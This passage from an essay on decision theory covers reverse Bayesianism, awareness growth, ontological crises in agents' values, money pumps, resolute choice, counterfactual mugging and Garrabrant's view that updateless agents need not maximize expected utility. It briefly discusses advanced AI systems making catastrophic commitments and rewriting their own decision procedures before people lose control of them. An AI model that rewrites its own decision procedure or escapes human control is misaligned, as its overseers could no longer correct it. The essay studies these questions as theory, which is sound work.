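| Neither cures | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| At least one damages the liver (five states) | not considered | 0.20 |

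At first she is indifferent between a bet that pays $30 if both drugs cure and one that pays $40 if only the first does, because each is worth $12 to her. Neither bet pays anything in the new states, so awareness consistency requires her to remain indifferent. The probabilities of the first two states must therefore stay in the ratio of 4 to 3. The same reasoning applies to any pair of old states, so giving the new states a total probability of 0.20 lowers each old probability by 20%.

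This is reverse Bayesianism, so called because it reverses ordinary conditionalization. If the patient later found out that neither drug harms the liver, conditionalization would remove the five new states and return her probabilities to 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. Reverse Bayesianism also applies to the doctors in Panama, who had to give some probability to states they had thought impossible. When an agent discovers a new act, the old states split but still cover every possibility, so the parts of each old state together have the probability it had before.

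The theorem doesn't determine the 0.20, which could have been any other number below 1. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesians have never said where an agent's first probabilities should come from either. In both theories, we can infer the probabilities from the agent's choices once it has formed them. That is a fair reply if the aim is to describe the agent. But to predict what a capable agent will do after a discovery, we often need the missing number. For example, whether the patient takes the drugs may depend on how likely she thinks they are to harm her liver.

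Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism: A Generalization*, also allow a discovery to rule out some of the old states.

### Savage's theorem with a changing list

Karni and Vierø use lotteries with known probabilities and don't let the agent divide its outcomes more finely. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, drops both restrictions. His agent moves between contexts, each with its own lists of outcomes and states. Either list can leave something out or be too coarse. For example, the planner of a nuclear plant on an island may not have thought of a tsunami, or may have thought of one without considering its direction.

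His six axioms adapt Savage's to an agent like this:

- In every context, the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.
- The agent's preference between two acts depends only on the states where they differ, even if it has since changed how it thinks about the other states.
- The agent ranks outcomes the same way whichever event it supposes has happened, unless it considers the event impossible.
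- Which of two events the agent would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prizes, even if its list of outcomes has changed in the meantime.
- In every context, there are two acts between which the agent isn't indifferent.
- The agent can always move to a context with finer states, for instance by taking some coin tosses into account, without disturbing its other preferences. Repeating this can make the events as improbable as the proof requires.

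Savage's theorem is the special case with only one context. His agent must have infinitely many states in mind, whereas Dietrich's can have a finite number at any time, as long as it could keep dividing them. This improves on one of Savage's least plausible structural axioms, because it is much easier for an agent to think of another coin toss than to have thought of them all.

According to Dietrich's theorem, an agent satisfies the axioms exactly when it maximizes expected utility in every context and follows three rules as its contexts change:

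1. The utilities of outcomes that appear on both lists change only in scale and zero point.
2. The probabilities of events that appear on both lists change only in proportion.
3. There are enough events, such as coin tosses, whose probabilities never change.

The second rule is close to reverse Bayesianism. The first allows the scale and zero point to change between contexts. Such a change never matters within a single context, but there may be no single scale that works for all contexts. Suppose a raffle offers flats and holidays on Monday, holidays and cars on Tuesday, and cars and flats on Wednesday, with a basic and a better version of each. A player thinks only about the prizes in that day's raffle. On Monday, she values an upgrade from the basic flat to the better one as much as the same upgrade for holidays. On Tuesday, she values the holiday and car upgrades equally. On Wednesday,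 she values the flat upgrade twice as much as the car upgrade.

Any two of these days have only two prizes in common, and she ranks those two in the same order on both days, so she follows the first rule. But no single utility function covers all six prizes, because the flat would have to be both as big an improvement as the car and twice as big. The representation theorem still holds without a fixed list, but it gives a family of utility functions, one for each context.

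Both rules apply only to outcomes and events that the agent conceives in the same way in both contexts. Dietrich gives the example of someone who thinks war between two countries is likely. When she splits it into "the first attacks the second" and "the second attacks the first", each seems unlikely, and she concludes that war is unlikely. None of the rules forbids this change, because she no longer has "war" as a single state. Similarly, if she merges two outcomes into one, she may value the result more than she valued either.

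### A singer in the shower

*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) describes someone staying at her friend Bob's flat who hears a person singing in the shower. She thinks the singer is equally likely to be Bob, who is a tenant, or the landlord, so "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" each have probability 1/2. Then it occurs to her that there might be another tenant. If the ratio of their probabilities must stay the same, the two claims must still be equally likely, which leaves zero probability that the other tenant is singing.

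This is a counterexample to a version of the rule that the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson discuss, in which the simplest propositions the agent had before must keep their proportions. Mahtani argues that no plausible restriction on which propositions the rule covers will give the right results. But the case is less of a problem if the rule applies to states. The sentence "a tenant is singing" is true at first only in the state in which Bob is singing, and later in two states. The states in which Bob or the landlord is singing can keep their proportions, perhaps at 1/3 each.

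Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, draws a similar lesson. He divides awareness growth into two stages: the agent first revises what it is aware of, then extends its beliefs. He argues that we need a theory of the first stage before we can formulate a rule like reverse Bayesianism for the second.

Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, gives an example in which you know nothing about the politics of your friend Jan, so you give a probability of 1/3 to each of liberal, centrist and conservative. Then you discover that there are two kinds of liberal, ordoliberals and classical liberals. It seems reasonable to give each of the four positions 1/4, as you would have done if you had known about all four from the beginning. But then the probability that Jan is a liberal rises from 1/3 to 1/2, even though the sentence "Jan is a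 liberal" covers no more than it used to.

Karni and Vierø's theorem forbids this when the split comes from a new act, since the parts of a split state should together keep its original probability. Dietrich's second rule permits it, because "centrist" and "conservative" are the only states on both lists, and they are still equally likely. So the two versions of reverse Bayesianism conflict on an ordinary refinement, over whether "liberal" is still the same event after you learn to divide it.

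Steele and Stefánsson think reverse Bayesianism isn't a general requirement of rationality. In one of their examples, you see your partner go into your best friend's house after she told you she would be working late. You become convinced that they are having an affair and aren't just good friends. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you. An affair now seems less likely, relative to friendship, than it did before. It would be odd to insist that the ratio of the two probabilities can't change, because it was high only while an affair seemed to be the only explanation for the lie.

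### A weaker rule

People often discover a possibility and learn something about it at the same time. *Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont 2021) gives a rule for this and illustrates it with a patient who might have disease A, B or C, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. His doctor calls to say that C has two variants, C1 and C2, and that his tests rule out C2. The patient can't conditionalize on this, because he never had a probability for "A, B or C1".

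Piermont's rule, extended Bayesianism, requires the patient's new probabilities to be ones he could have reached by first dividing C's probability between its variants however he likes and then conditionalizing. If he splits it evenly, C1 and C2 get 1/8 each, and after he rules out C2, the probabilities are 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C1. Depending on how he splits C, the probability of A could be anywhere from 1/2 to 2/3. But A must remain twice as likely as B, because the news didn't rule out any part of either.

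The rule can also be stated in terms of bets. A patient who preferred betting on one event to betting on another may reverse this preference only if the news ruled out part of the event he used to favour. When the agent discovers nothing new, the rule reduces to conditionalization.

Sometimes the rule hardly constrains the agent. Suppose the doctor instead tells the patient that he has a gene he had never heard of, and that each of the three diseases can occur with or without it. Before he conditionalizes, he can divide each disease's probability between having the gene and not having it however he likes. If he thinks people with A almost never have the gene, the probability of A falls to nearly zero. The rule only requires him not to give a positive probability to anything he used to think impossible. Piermont compares evidence like this to a paradigm shift and thinks it is right that the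 rule doesn't determine how the agent responds to it.

His rule doesn't settle the case of Jan's politics. If you discover that there are two kinds of liberal and learn nothing else, your probability that Jan is a liberal has to stay at 1/3. But if hearing about the distinction counts as evidence about how political views are distributed, your probabilities can change. We can usually describe a discovery either way, so the rule constrains an agent only after we have decided what the agent learned.

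### A bookmaker who knows more words

None of these rules comes from an argument about avoidable losses, though such an argument seems easy to make. Before you hear about the two kinds of liberal, your probability that Jan is a liberal is 1/3, so you sell a bookmaker a ticket that pays $12 if Jan is a liberal for its fair price of $4. He then explains the distinction, your probability rises to 1/2, and you buy the ticket back for $6. You have lost $2 whether or not Jan is a liberal.

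But he could do this only because he knew about ordoliberals and you didn't. The bookmaker with the calculator had the same kind of advantage. By contrast, when the sailor's bookmaker exploited the way she would change her mind about the storm, they both knew that the barometer might fall. Pettigrew points out that you can't consider in advance how you would respond to a particular new possibility, because considering it makes you aware of it. Since a money pump has to work on an agent who knows what is coming, it can't depend on a specific discovery that the agent has yet to make.

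A bookmaker who doesn't know what you are about to discover can't be sure of winning. Suppose you are equally likely to hear about two kinds of liberal, two kinds of centrist or two kinds of conservative, and in each case you would give probability 1/4 to each of the four resulting positions. Your probability that Jan is a liberal then rises to 1/2 in the first case and falls to 1/4 in the other two. If the bookmaker buys the ticket for $4 and sells it back at your new price, he makes $2 in the first case and loses $1 in each of the others, so he breaks even on average.

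Pettigrew's betting argument for awareness growth generalizes this. He proves that a bookmaker who knows every way you might respond can guarantee a profit unless your present probabilities are some weighted average of the possible later ones. Your probability for "liberal" is 1/3, which is the average of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. He calls this condition the Weak Reflection Principle and considers that it constrains you very little. You could respond bizarrely to one discovery and still satisfy it, as long as you would respond to some other discovery in an equally bizarre way that balanced it out.

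### Six arguments that stop agreeing

The betting argument is one of six that Pettigrew examines. All six support conditionalization as the right response to evidence. Three are about money or other practical benefits, and three are about accuracy. When he applies them to awareness growth, they support three different rules:

- Anything Goes: Two of the arguments compare plans for changing one's beliefs by their expected results. To calculate these, the agent needs a probability for each thing it might find out. It has none for discoveries that it can't yet describe, so the arguments don't rule out any plan.
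- Weak Reflection: Two arguments ask whether the agent's earlier and later beliefs together guarantee a worse result than some alternative would have. They require only that the earlier beliefs be an average of the possible later ones.
- Conservatism: Two arguments use the agent's old beliefs to judge its new ones. If a possibility merely splits, the old beliefs recommend themselves, so "liberal" must stay at 1/3. But if a possibility turns up that was not on the list at all, such as Jan being a leftist, the old beliefs no longer cover everything that might be true, and these arguments don't support any particular response.

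Pettigrew thinks Conservatism is too strict, since assigning probability 1/4 to each of the four positions seems reasonable. In his view, your old beliefs have authority over your new ones only as long as you still see the world through them. If you realize you would have started with different beliefs had you known about more possibilities, you may lose confidence in the ones you have. He thinks no rule determines when this should happen, and we can only describe when it does. For example, finding out about leftists will probably change what you believe about Jan, but not what you believe about the number of white rhinos.

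This is a plausible account of people, but it considerably weakens the coherence argument. Whether an agent keeps its old proportions after a discovery now depends on its psychology or design, so we can't predict it from the agent's coherence alone.

Possible losses still limit which probabilities you can reasonably hold after the discovery. Suppose you have just heard that Jan might be a leftist, but still give 1/3 to each of the three old positions. You would pay £1 for a bet that returns £3 if she is a liberal, and the same for bets on centrist and conservative. If you buy all three, you break even if she holds any of these positions and lose £3 if she is a leftist. You can see for yourself that you might lose and can't profit, so you have a reason to change your probabilities. But any probabilities for the four positions that add up to 100% and leave something for "leftist" will protect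 you from this kind of loss, so avoiding it gives you no reason to choose one such set over another.

### Plans made too early

An agent could try to avoid changing course by choosing a policy at the start and sticking to it, whatever it finds out. This is roughly what an updateless agent does. It judges policies by their value from its starting point, and still counts possibilities that its observations have ruled out. The essay *Open-minded updatelessness* describes how this can go wrong if the agent isn't aware of everything that matters. A player might commit to a strategy in a board game and then discover a crucial rule halfway through. An agent that commits earlier has had less time to think of such things. The essay warns that an advanced AI system could make a catastrophic commitment, for instance because it had never conceived of an attitude to fairness that the other side in a negotiation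 holds.

The essay proposes that whenever the agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it should work out which policy it would have chosen at the start if it had known about that possibility, and follow that policy from then on. Pettigrew suggests a similar approach for beliefs, in which the agent chooses new starting probabilities over the longer list of possibilities and then updates them on all the evidence so far.

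To do this, the agent needs starting probabilities for possibilities it hadn't thought of when it started. It has to make them up afterwards, and its original beliefs and values don't determine what they should be. So the agent is consistent with a starting point that it partly made up later. That may still be better than sticking to a plan it made in ignorance, but other agents will find it harder to rely on its commitments, since they can't know which discoveries would lead it to reconsider.

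### Expecting to be surprised

We can't consider a specific possibility without becoming aware of it, but we can expect surprises in general. A birdwatcher on an unexplored island has no names for the species she is about to see, but she can still bet on whether the next bird will belong to a new one. Schipper studies beliefs of this kind. The oldest rule he discusses, from the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, assigns a probability of 1/(*T* + 1) that the next bird belongs to a new species after *T* sightings, and *m*/(*T* + 1) that it belongs to a species she has seen *m* times.

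Suppose her first three sightings are two parrots and a heron. She then gives probability 2/4 to the next bird being a parrot, 1/4 to a heron and 1/4 to something new. If it is an owl, the probabilities become 2/5 for a parrot and 1/5 each for a heron, an owl and something new. Parrots are still twice as likely as herons, so the rule satisfies reverse Bayesianism, and it also supplies the number that Karni and Vierø had to leave open. A more general rule has two parameters, one of which determines how much each new species makes her expect further ones. Schipper proves that this rule also satisfies reverse Bayesianism, though some other reasonable-looking rules don't.

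A bookmaker can trade bets with the birdwatcher on whether the next species will be new without knowing more about the island than she does. So the argument from avoidable loss applies to her expectation of finding a new species, but it can't apply to her beliefs about owls until she has seen one.

Her values are harder to handle, because she would have to say how good a surprise is without knowing what it will be. Karni and Vierø (2016) extend their theory to agents who expect to make discoveries, and assign a utility to consequences that the agent can't yet imagine and that may not exist. We can think of this utility as measuring the agent's attitude to the unknown, since an adventurous person may assign a higher utility than a timid one to the same unknown. It doesn't constrain how much either of them will value what they later discover.

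Another approach is to include "none of the above" in the list of possibilities from the start, so that every expansion refines that item. Many philosophers consider such catch-all propositions defective. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues that this doesn't show orthodox Bayesianism to be inadequate. On her view, awareness grows when the agent gets better at telling possibilities apart, and the orthodox theory captures this well. Jeffrey's theory seems well suited to a catch-all, because it lets an agent assign a utility to a proposition without first listing the ways it could come true. But once the agent can list some of them, the averaging rule only requires their utilities to average out to the catch-all's utility at that point, and the rule allows the agent to revise that utility too.

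### A corridor with an extra place

Unlike the agents in all of these cases, the physician who gives up the four humours does not keep most of the old list. Peter de Blanc examined this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He uses "ontology" to mean the model of the world that an agent uses to make predictions. If an agent's utility function assigns numbers to the states of one model and the agent then adopts a better model, its utility function still applies to states that it no longer believes in.

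De Blanc's procedure relies on the agent having the same actions available in both models. It looks for a translation in each direction between the old states and the new ones. A translation may be probabilistic, so that a state in one model corresponds half to one state in the other model and half to another. In a good translation, translating a new state into the old model and then taking an action, such as a step to the right, gives the same result as taking the action first and then translating. When no translation does this perfectly, the procedure looks for the one with the smallest errors. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states to which it corresponds.

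In his example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor with four places in a row and then adopts a model with five. It can step left or right, but stays where it is if it steps towards the wall at either end.

No perfect translation exists. The leftmost place in the new model would have to correspond to the leftmost place in the old one, because those are the only places where stepping left changes nothing. Steps to the right from there would then match the new second, third and fourth places to the old second, third and fourth. The new fifth place would also have to correspond to the old fourth, because stepping right changes nothing in either. But stepping left leads from the new fifth place to the new fourth, and from the old fourth place to the old third. So the new fourth place would have to correspond to both the old third and the old fourth.

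We therefore need a compromise, such as the one in this table. The last two columns show the new utilities for an agent that wanted only to reach the right-hand end of the old corridor and for one that preferred to be further right.

| New place | Corresponds to old place | Old utilities 0, 0, 0, 1 | Old utilities 0, 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, half each | 0 | 1.5 |
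| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Both results look sensible, but the first would be wrong if the agent valued the fourth place because it was three steps from the left-hand wall, perhaps to keep clear of something there. In the old model, "at the right-hand wall" and "three steps from the left-hand wall" described the same place, but in the new model they describe the fifth and fourth places respectively. The old utility function, a list of four numbers, is the same whichever description the agent had in mind. The translation uses the right-hand wall description because walls affect how the agent can move, which may not be what the agent cared about.

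### Values that don't mention physics

It would be simpler if the agent never had to translate its values. Vanessa Kosoy published infra-Bayesian physicalism in 2021 partly to make this possible. In her theory, the agent has beliefs about what programs output, about the physical world, and about how the two are connected. Its utility depends only on which programs the universe runs and what they output. Roughly, the universe runs a program if a different output from that program would have meant a different physical state of the universe.

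As in Wei Dai's theory, the agent's values concern how programs run. If the agent switches from a theory of particles to a theory of fields, it has to revise its beliefs about which programs are running, but its utility function stays the same. If a person's mind is a computation, for example, the agent can care about that person without its utility function referring to what brains are made of. Kosoy in effect restores the third condition by choosing a fixed domain, since the list of all possible programs never grows.

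An infra-Bayesian agent still has a utility function, but it can have a set of probability distributions instead of one, and it chooses the policy with the highest expected utility in the worst case. Suppose the agent knows only that the chance of rain is between 30% and 70%. A ticket that pays $1 if it rains then has an expected payoff of at least 30 cents, and so does a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry. If the agent tosses a fair coin to decide which ticket to take, it has a 50% chance of winning whatever the chance of rain. The agent is therefore indifferent between the two tickets but prefers the coin toss to either one, which violates the independence axiom.

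The agent is also not allowed to treat a program's running as bad in itself. This restriction, the monotonicity principle, follows from how the theory treats evidence. The agent can have evidence that the universe is running a program, but its hypotheses always include some in which the universe runs more programs than the evidence requires. If the agent thought it bad that a certain program runs, the worst case would always be that the program is running anyway, and nothing the agent did would make a difference.

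This is a serious restriction if minds are programs. Many people think a life of nothing but suffering would be better not lived, and an agent under the monotonicity principle can't have that preference. It can prefer that the person be happy instead, but not that the person not exist. So the theory preserves only some of the values an agent might have across changes in physics.

It also requires someone to express the values as facts about programs. A person who wants friends would have to specify which computations count as a friend, and a mistake in that specification is like a mistake in translation, except that it happens at the beginning.

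### What could make a translation right

We could require a translation to agree with the agent's old choices wherever both models apply. This rules out many translations, but in the old corridor an agent that likes the wall makes exactly the same choices as one that likes being three steps from the other wall. In general, two descriptions that always applied to the same states in the old model can apply to different states in the new one, and past behaviour can't show which one the agent cared about.

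De Blanc requires states to correspond if they respond to actions in the same way, which narrows the choice further. But suppose an agent learns that some of the people it deals with could be perfect imitations. A friend and an imitation respond in the same way to everything the agent does, so both correspond to the old state "my friend is here" and get the same utility. Someone who cared about the friend would consider this a mistake.

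Coherence can't determine which translation is right either. Every candidate utility function gives the agent complete preferences in the new model that satisfy all the axioms. A bookmaker can't profit from a translation just because it is wrong, since the agent follows its new preferences just as consistently as it would the right ones. If the agent loses something it valued, it does so without making any trade it would now regret.

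We would need to know why the agent valued the old outcome. The physician's case is easy if he wanted balanced humours only because he thought they made people well. "The patient recovers" means much the same to him before and after he gives up the theory of humours, so he should now value whatever makes patients recover, and any other translation would be wrong. De Blanc suggested studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes, which might reveal whether they usually reason like this. But this reasoning won't work for everyone. Someone who has devoted her life to saving souls for their own sake, and then stops believing in souls, may find that nothing she still believes in is what she was after. She can decide to care about people's happiness instead, but her old preferences don't make that choice more correct than caring about their honesty or giving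 up the project.

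## Outcomes that depend on the agent's own decision procedure

The last of the four conditions is that an outcome's value doesn't depend on how the agent decides or on what might have happened instead. We can often restore this condition by counting what might have happened as part of the outcome, as with Allais's subjects. But the argument that an agent loses money by violating independence also relies on this condition, and an agent can reject the condition there without redescribing the outcomes.

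### Paying to avoid an offer

*Money-Pump Arguments* describes someone who prefers $1 million for certain to a coin toss for $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. But she prefers a 1/3 chance of $3 million to a 2/3 chance of $1 million, because now she risks getting nothing either way. These preferences violate Independence, since a 2/3 chance of tossing the coin is a 1/3 chance of $3 million.

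Suppose she has a ticket for the throw of a die. If the die shows 1 to 4, she can toss a coin for $3 million. If it shows 5 or 6, she gets nothing. Before the throw, a dealer tells her that she can pay him $100 to leave her alone. If she doesn't pay and the die shows 1 to 4, he will offer her $1 million in place of the coin toss. She has three plans to choose from, which she ranks in this order, best first:

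| Plan | Result |
|---|---|
| Don't pay, and refuse the million | 1/3 chance of $3 million |
| Pay the $100 | 1/3 chance of $3 million, less $100 whatever happens |
| Don't pay, and accept the million | 2/3 chance of $1 million |

She knows that if the die shows 1 to 4, she will have to choose between a certain million and a coin toss, and she will take the million. So if she doesn't pay, she will get a 2/3 chance of $1 million, which she likes less than paying. She therefore pays $100 and has the same ticket as before. If she had kept her money and refused the million, she would have been $100 better off however the die and the coin landed.

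The argument assumes that if the die shows 3, she then compares the million with the coin toss as though nobody had thrown a die. Before the throw, the risk of a 5 or 6 made the larger prize more attractive to her, but now she ignores that risk. This is Gustafsson's assumption that only what the agent can still reach matters, which Thornley's policy also conflicted with in the case of the egg and the album.

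The pump works only if her preferences reverse, but they don't have to be complete. A second agent might prefer the certain million to the coin toss and be indifferent between the 2/3 chance of $1 million and the 1/3 chance of $3 million. Gustafsson handles this case by reducing the million slightly. If this second agent still prefers a certain $999,900 to the coin toss, she must prefer the 1/3 chance of $3 million to a 2/3 chance of $999,900, so her preferences reverse. This step needs further assumptions, including completeness and transitivity.

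A similar pump works on Allais's subjects. Suppose a coin toss decides which of his two problems a subject faces, and in each problem she starts with the option she likes less. She would pay $10 in either problem to swap it for the other option. Whether she swaps in both problems or in neither, her overall chances are 16.5% of winning $2,500, 50% of winning $2,400 and 33.5% of winning nothing. She can foresee that she will pay $10 without changing these chances, so she pays $5 before the toss to avoid the offers.

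### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Whether the dealer profits depends on how his customer plans.

A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now, without asking whether she will later abandon it. She doesn't pay the $100, because she intends to refuse the million, but she accepts it when the time comes. The dealer needs a different series of offers to profit from her. Suppose she starts with a ticket that pays $1 million if the die shows 1 to 4. She pays $100 to exchange it for a ticket that lets her toss for $3 million on the same numbers. If one of those numbers comes up, she pays another $100 to take the $1 million instead of the toss. She ends up with what her original ticket would have paid, minus the $100 or $200 she spent on trades.

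The chooser who pays $100 to be left alone is sophisticated, meaning that she predicts her later choices and picks the best plan she will actually carry out.

A resolute chooser picks the best plan at the start and carries it out, even if she would choose differently were she facing the later decision afresh. She keeps the $100 and refuses the million, so the dealer gets nothing.

Ihor Kendiukhov's *On The Independence Axiom*, a March 2026 online forum post, uses resolute choice to argue that rational agents can do without independence. It relies on Peter Hammond's 1988 result that an agent must satisfy independence if it always carries out its plans and its choices depend only on what is still possible. Kendiukhov points out that carrying out its plans is enough to protect the agent, so it can give up the second requirement and violate independence safely. He first claimed that sophisticated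 choosers were also safe, but corrected this after Thornley pointed out that they can pay for something they could have kept for free.

### Refusing a million dollars

Gustafsson thinks resolute choice looks less attractive once we ask how it works. Suppose the die shows 3 and the resolute chooser turns down a million dollars. If she still prefers the million, she is acting against her own preference, which he considers irrational. She had a reason for her plan when the alternative was a 2/3 chance of a million, but now the million is certain.

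Perhaps adopting the plan changed what she prefers. Then she has escaped the dealer only by giving up the preferences she was supposed to be defending. Or perhaps she made herself unable to accept the million. Gustafsson replies that this would be an extra option at the start, which the original problem doesn't include. We could add that option, but we could also make it so expensive that she wouldn't take it.

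She might instead say that she cares about keeping to her plans, so taking the million after planning to refuse it is a worse outcome than the coin toss. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about this for its own sake, much as it is irrational to finish a bad meal because one has paid for it. He accepts that this judgement goes beyond a purely formal theory of rationality. Broome had to make the same kind of judgement about whether Maurice could reasonably care about looking cowardly. We can't predict from such judgements what a capable agent will do, because it may care about its plans even if that is irrational.

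Kendiukhov answers that she may have only one preference throughout, about her overall chances as they stood at the start. Refusing the million is part of the plan that gives her the best chances, so she neither acts against her preference nor changes it. Gustafsson's objection assumes that her real preference is the one she would have if her life had begun after the throw.

This answer makes her consistent, but it seems strange to refuse a million dollars because of a 5 or 6 that didn't come up. In another puzzle, caring about what didn't happen looks more sensible.

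### Counterfactual mugging

A predictor who is always right tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $50. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $1 million, but only if you would have paid the $50 on tails. The coin has landed tails. Do you pay?

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | $1,000,000 | −$50 | $499,975 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

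Vladimir Nesov introduced this puzzle in *Counterfactual Mugging*, with stakes of $100 and $10,000. If you consider only what can still happen, you should refuse, because paying costs $50 and gets you nothing. But if you had heard the problem described before the toss, you would have wanted to be a person who pays. The calculation in favour of paying, described in *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, gives each side of the coin a probability of 1/2 because that was its probability before the toss. An updateless agent still uses those probabilities after seeing tails, so it pays.

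An agent that considers only what can still happen would give a lot to avoid reasoning that way. Before the toss, it would pay a lawyer thousands of dollars for a contract forcing it to hand over the $50, which an updateless agent would do without a contract.

Participants in the discussion also devised a symmetric version. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks for $50, and pays $1 million if you would have handed over the $50 had it landed the other way. People who pay end up with $999,950 whether the coin lands heads or tails, while people who refuse end up with nothing. Here we don't have to weigh a loss in one branch against a gain in the other. But someone who refuses can still argue that by the time the predictor asks her, nothing she does affects whether she gets the million. Kendiukhov thinks the symmetric version mainly challenges the theory that agents should consider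 only what their actions cause, and challenges independence less.

### Does paying violate independence?

The original puzzle can look like a counterexample to independence. Let P be losing $50, N be losing nothing, and M be the outcome on heads, which is a million dollars if you would have paid and nothing otherwise. You prefer N to P, but you also prefer an even chance of P or M to an even chance of N or M, which independence seems to forbid.

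But M isn't the same in the two mixtures, since it is $1 million in the mixture with P and nothing in the mixture with N. If we compare whole policies instead, paying gives you an even chance of gaining $1 million or losing $50, and refusing always gives you nothing. Someone who prefers the policy of paying can satisfy independence among all such lotteries. A critic of *On The Independence Axiom* argues more generally that updateless agents can have an ordinary utility function and use it to choose policies instead of single actions. Wei Dai's agent does this by considering how its output affects many programs at once.

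This reply seems right, so counterfactual mugging doesn't refute independence. But it does give an agent a reason to reject the assumption the dealer relied on, because an agent that pays the $50 does so for the sake of a branch it can no longer reach.

### Garrabrant's argument

Scott Garrabrant, one of the developers of logical induction, concluded in 2022 that utility theory rests on a mistake. His argument has three steps:

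1. Reflectively stable agents are updateless. An agent is reflectively stable if it wouldn't want to change how it makes decisions.
2. The arguments for expected utility that he knows of assume that an agent which makes an observation stops caring about the possibilities it rules out.
3. Updateless agents don't stop caring about them, so these arguments give them no reason to satisfy independence.

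He claims only that rational agents don't need a utility function, not that they can't have one. An updateless agent could instead start with any complete and transitive ranking of lotteries, work out which lottery each policy leads to, and choose the policy whose lottery it ranks highest.

The woman with the ticket could be such an agent. She ranks a 1/3 chance of $3 million above a 2/3 chance of $1 million, so her policy is to keep the $100 and refuse the million. She violates independence but never departs from her plan. Her case is a counterexample to one reader's view that an updateless agent must already accept independence for its plans to be consistent over time.

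Cases like counterfactual mugging support the claim about stability. An agent that would refuse to pay has a reason to rewrite itself before the toss. But that reason applies only to coins that haven't landed, because an agent that already knows a coin landed tails gains nothing by becoming one that pays. So the argument supports becoming updateless about the future, and an agent might do that while still ignoring every possibility it had ruled out before it changed.

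The claim about the existing arguments is better supported. Kendiukhov considers a careful defence of independence that Benja Fallenstein wrote in 2012, in which a perfect reasoner ranks complete plans in advance. Fallenstein argues that if one result of an experiment would make a plan look better to you, and the other would make it look no worse, the plan should already look better to you. In the ticket example, the plan to accept the million looks better if the die shows 1 to 4 and no worse if it shows 5 or 6, so it should look better before the throw. Even when ranking plans in advance, the reasoner still has to disregard something, because the plan looks better on 1 to 4 only to someone who then ignores the 5 and 6.

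Another objection is that an agent that has made an observation can't affect worlds where it observed something else, and it would be crazy to base a choice on something it can't affect. Garrabrant answered that in counterfactual mugging, you see the coin land tails and your choice still affects what happens on heads. One could say that you haven't really observed tails, since the predictor may only be imagining you, but he thinks that true observations would then probably never happen in practice.

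This is a good answer for agents whose choices someone is predicting. No one is predicting the woman with the ticket, so refusing the million doesn't change what she gets on a 5 or 6. Garrabrant conceded that his answer doesn't apply directly to ordinary coin tosses like those in Yudkowsky's case for independence. He argued that the reasoning about those tosses depends on a step we reject elsewhere, so we should be open to agents that never take that step.

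Garrabrant said that machine learning probably wouldn't produce updateless systems before people had lost control of them. But he thought that systems that understood themselves and could easily modify themselves might quickly become updateless. In his view, the reasons to expect such systems to develop a utility function are equally reasons to expect them to become updateless, in which case they might not have a utility function.

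### A single decision

Nesov argued in the same discussion that it isn't clear what coherence would mean for an updateless agent. Decisions are coherent when they fit together, so there has to be more than one. An updateless agent makes a single decision, which is to choose a policy for every situation it might face, so there is no other decision for it to fit with.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern choices from many different sets of options. The woman with the ticket picks one of three plans, but to find out whether she satisfies independence, we also have to know whether she would take a guaranteed million over a coin toss if nobody had thrown a die. For an agent that has already chosen a policy for its whole life, this amounts to asking what it would have done if someone had prohibited most of its policies after its preferences were settled but just before it chose, which never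 happens.

The agent's one choice maximizes expected utility for some utility function, but by Shah's argument so does any behaviour. An outside observer can't test whether a particular utility function fits the agent by watching it make more choices, because it has only one to make.

Garrabrant agreed with Nesov that it is odd to describe updateless agents as maximizing expected utility. But Nesov didn't agree that expected utility is a mistake, or at least not more of one than updatelessness. He thinks every decision theory needs some concept of coherence, though he is unsure which. An updateless agent's individual actions can conflict with everything it seems to want, as when it hands over $50 for nothing, and they make sense only as part of its policy. In his view, expected utility theory disregards possibilities without good reason, and updatelessness lacks a notion of coherence, so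 neither is complete enough to refute the other.

His caution seems justified. If we can assess only an agent's complete policy, almost nothing it does on a given day counts as incoherent, and we can't use coherence to predict what it will do tomorrow.

### When a mixture beats both options

Garrabrant has also proposed a theory of what preferences without independence might look like, which he calls geometric rationality. The agent has several utility functions, each with values between 0 and 1, and gives each a weight. To evaluate a lottery, it works out the expected utility according to each function and then takes the weighted geometric mean of the results. With two equally weighted functions *u* and *v*, the value of a lottery L is

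√(E(*u*) × E(*v*)),

where E(*u*) and E(*v*) are the two expected utilities of L. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer is the special case with one function.

In the hospital case with one kidney, let *u* be 1 if Ann gets it and 0 if Bob does, and let *v* be the reverse. Giving it to Ann has a value of √(1 × 0) = 0, and so does giving it to Bob. A fair coin toss has a value of √(1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2. So the coin toss is better than either option it mixes, and we don't need to redescribe the outcomes to get this result.

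Garrabrant's main example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who make decisions together. Alice would rather live in Atlanta and Bob would rather live in Boston. There is also an 80% chance that Bob will get his dream job in California, in which case they will go there. The following utilities fit the story:

| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Boston | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
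| California | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |

We can compare the products directly, because taking square roots doesn't change their order. If Atlanta and Boston were the only options, the couple would choose Boston. But now they need a plan for what to do if Bob doesn't get the job.

- With Atlanta as the alternative, Alice's expected utility is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44 and Bob's is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82. The product is about 0.36.
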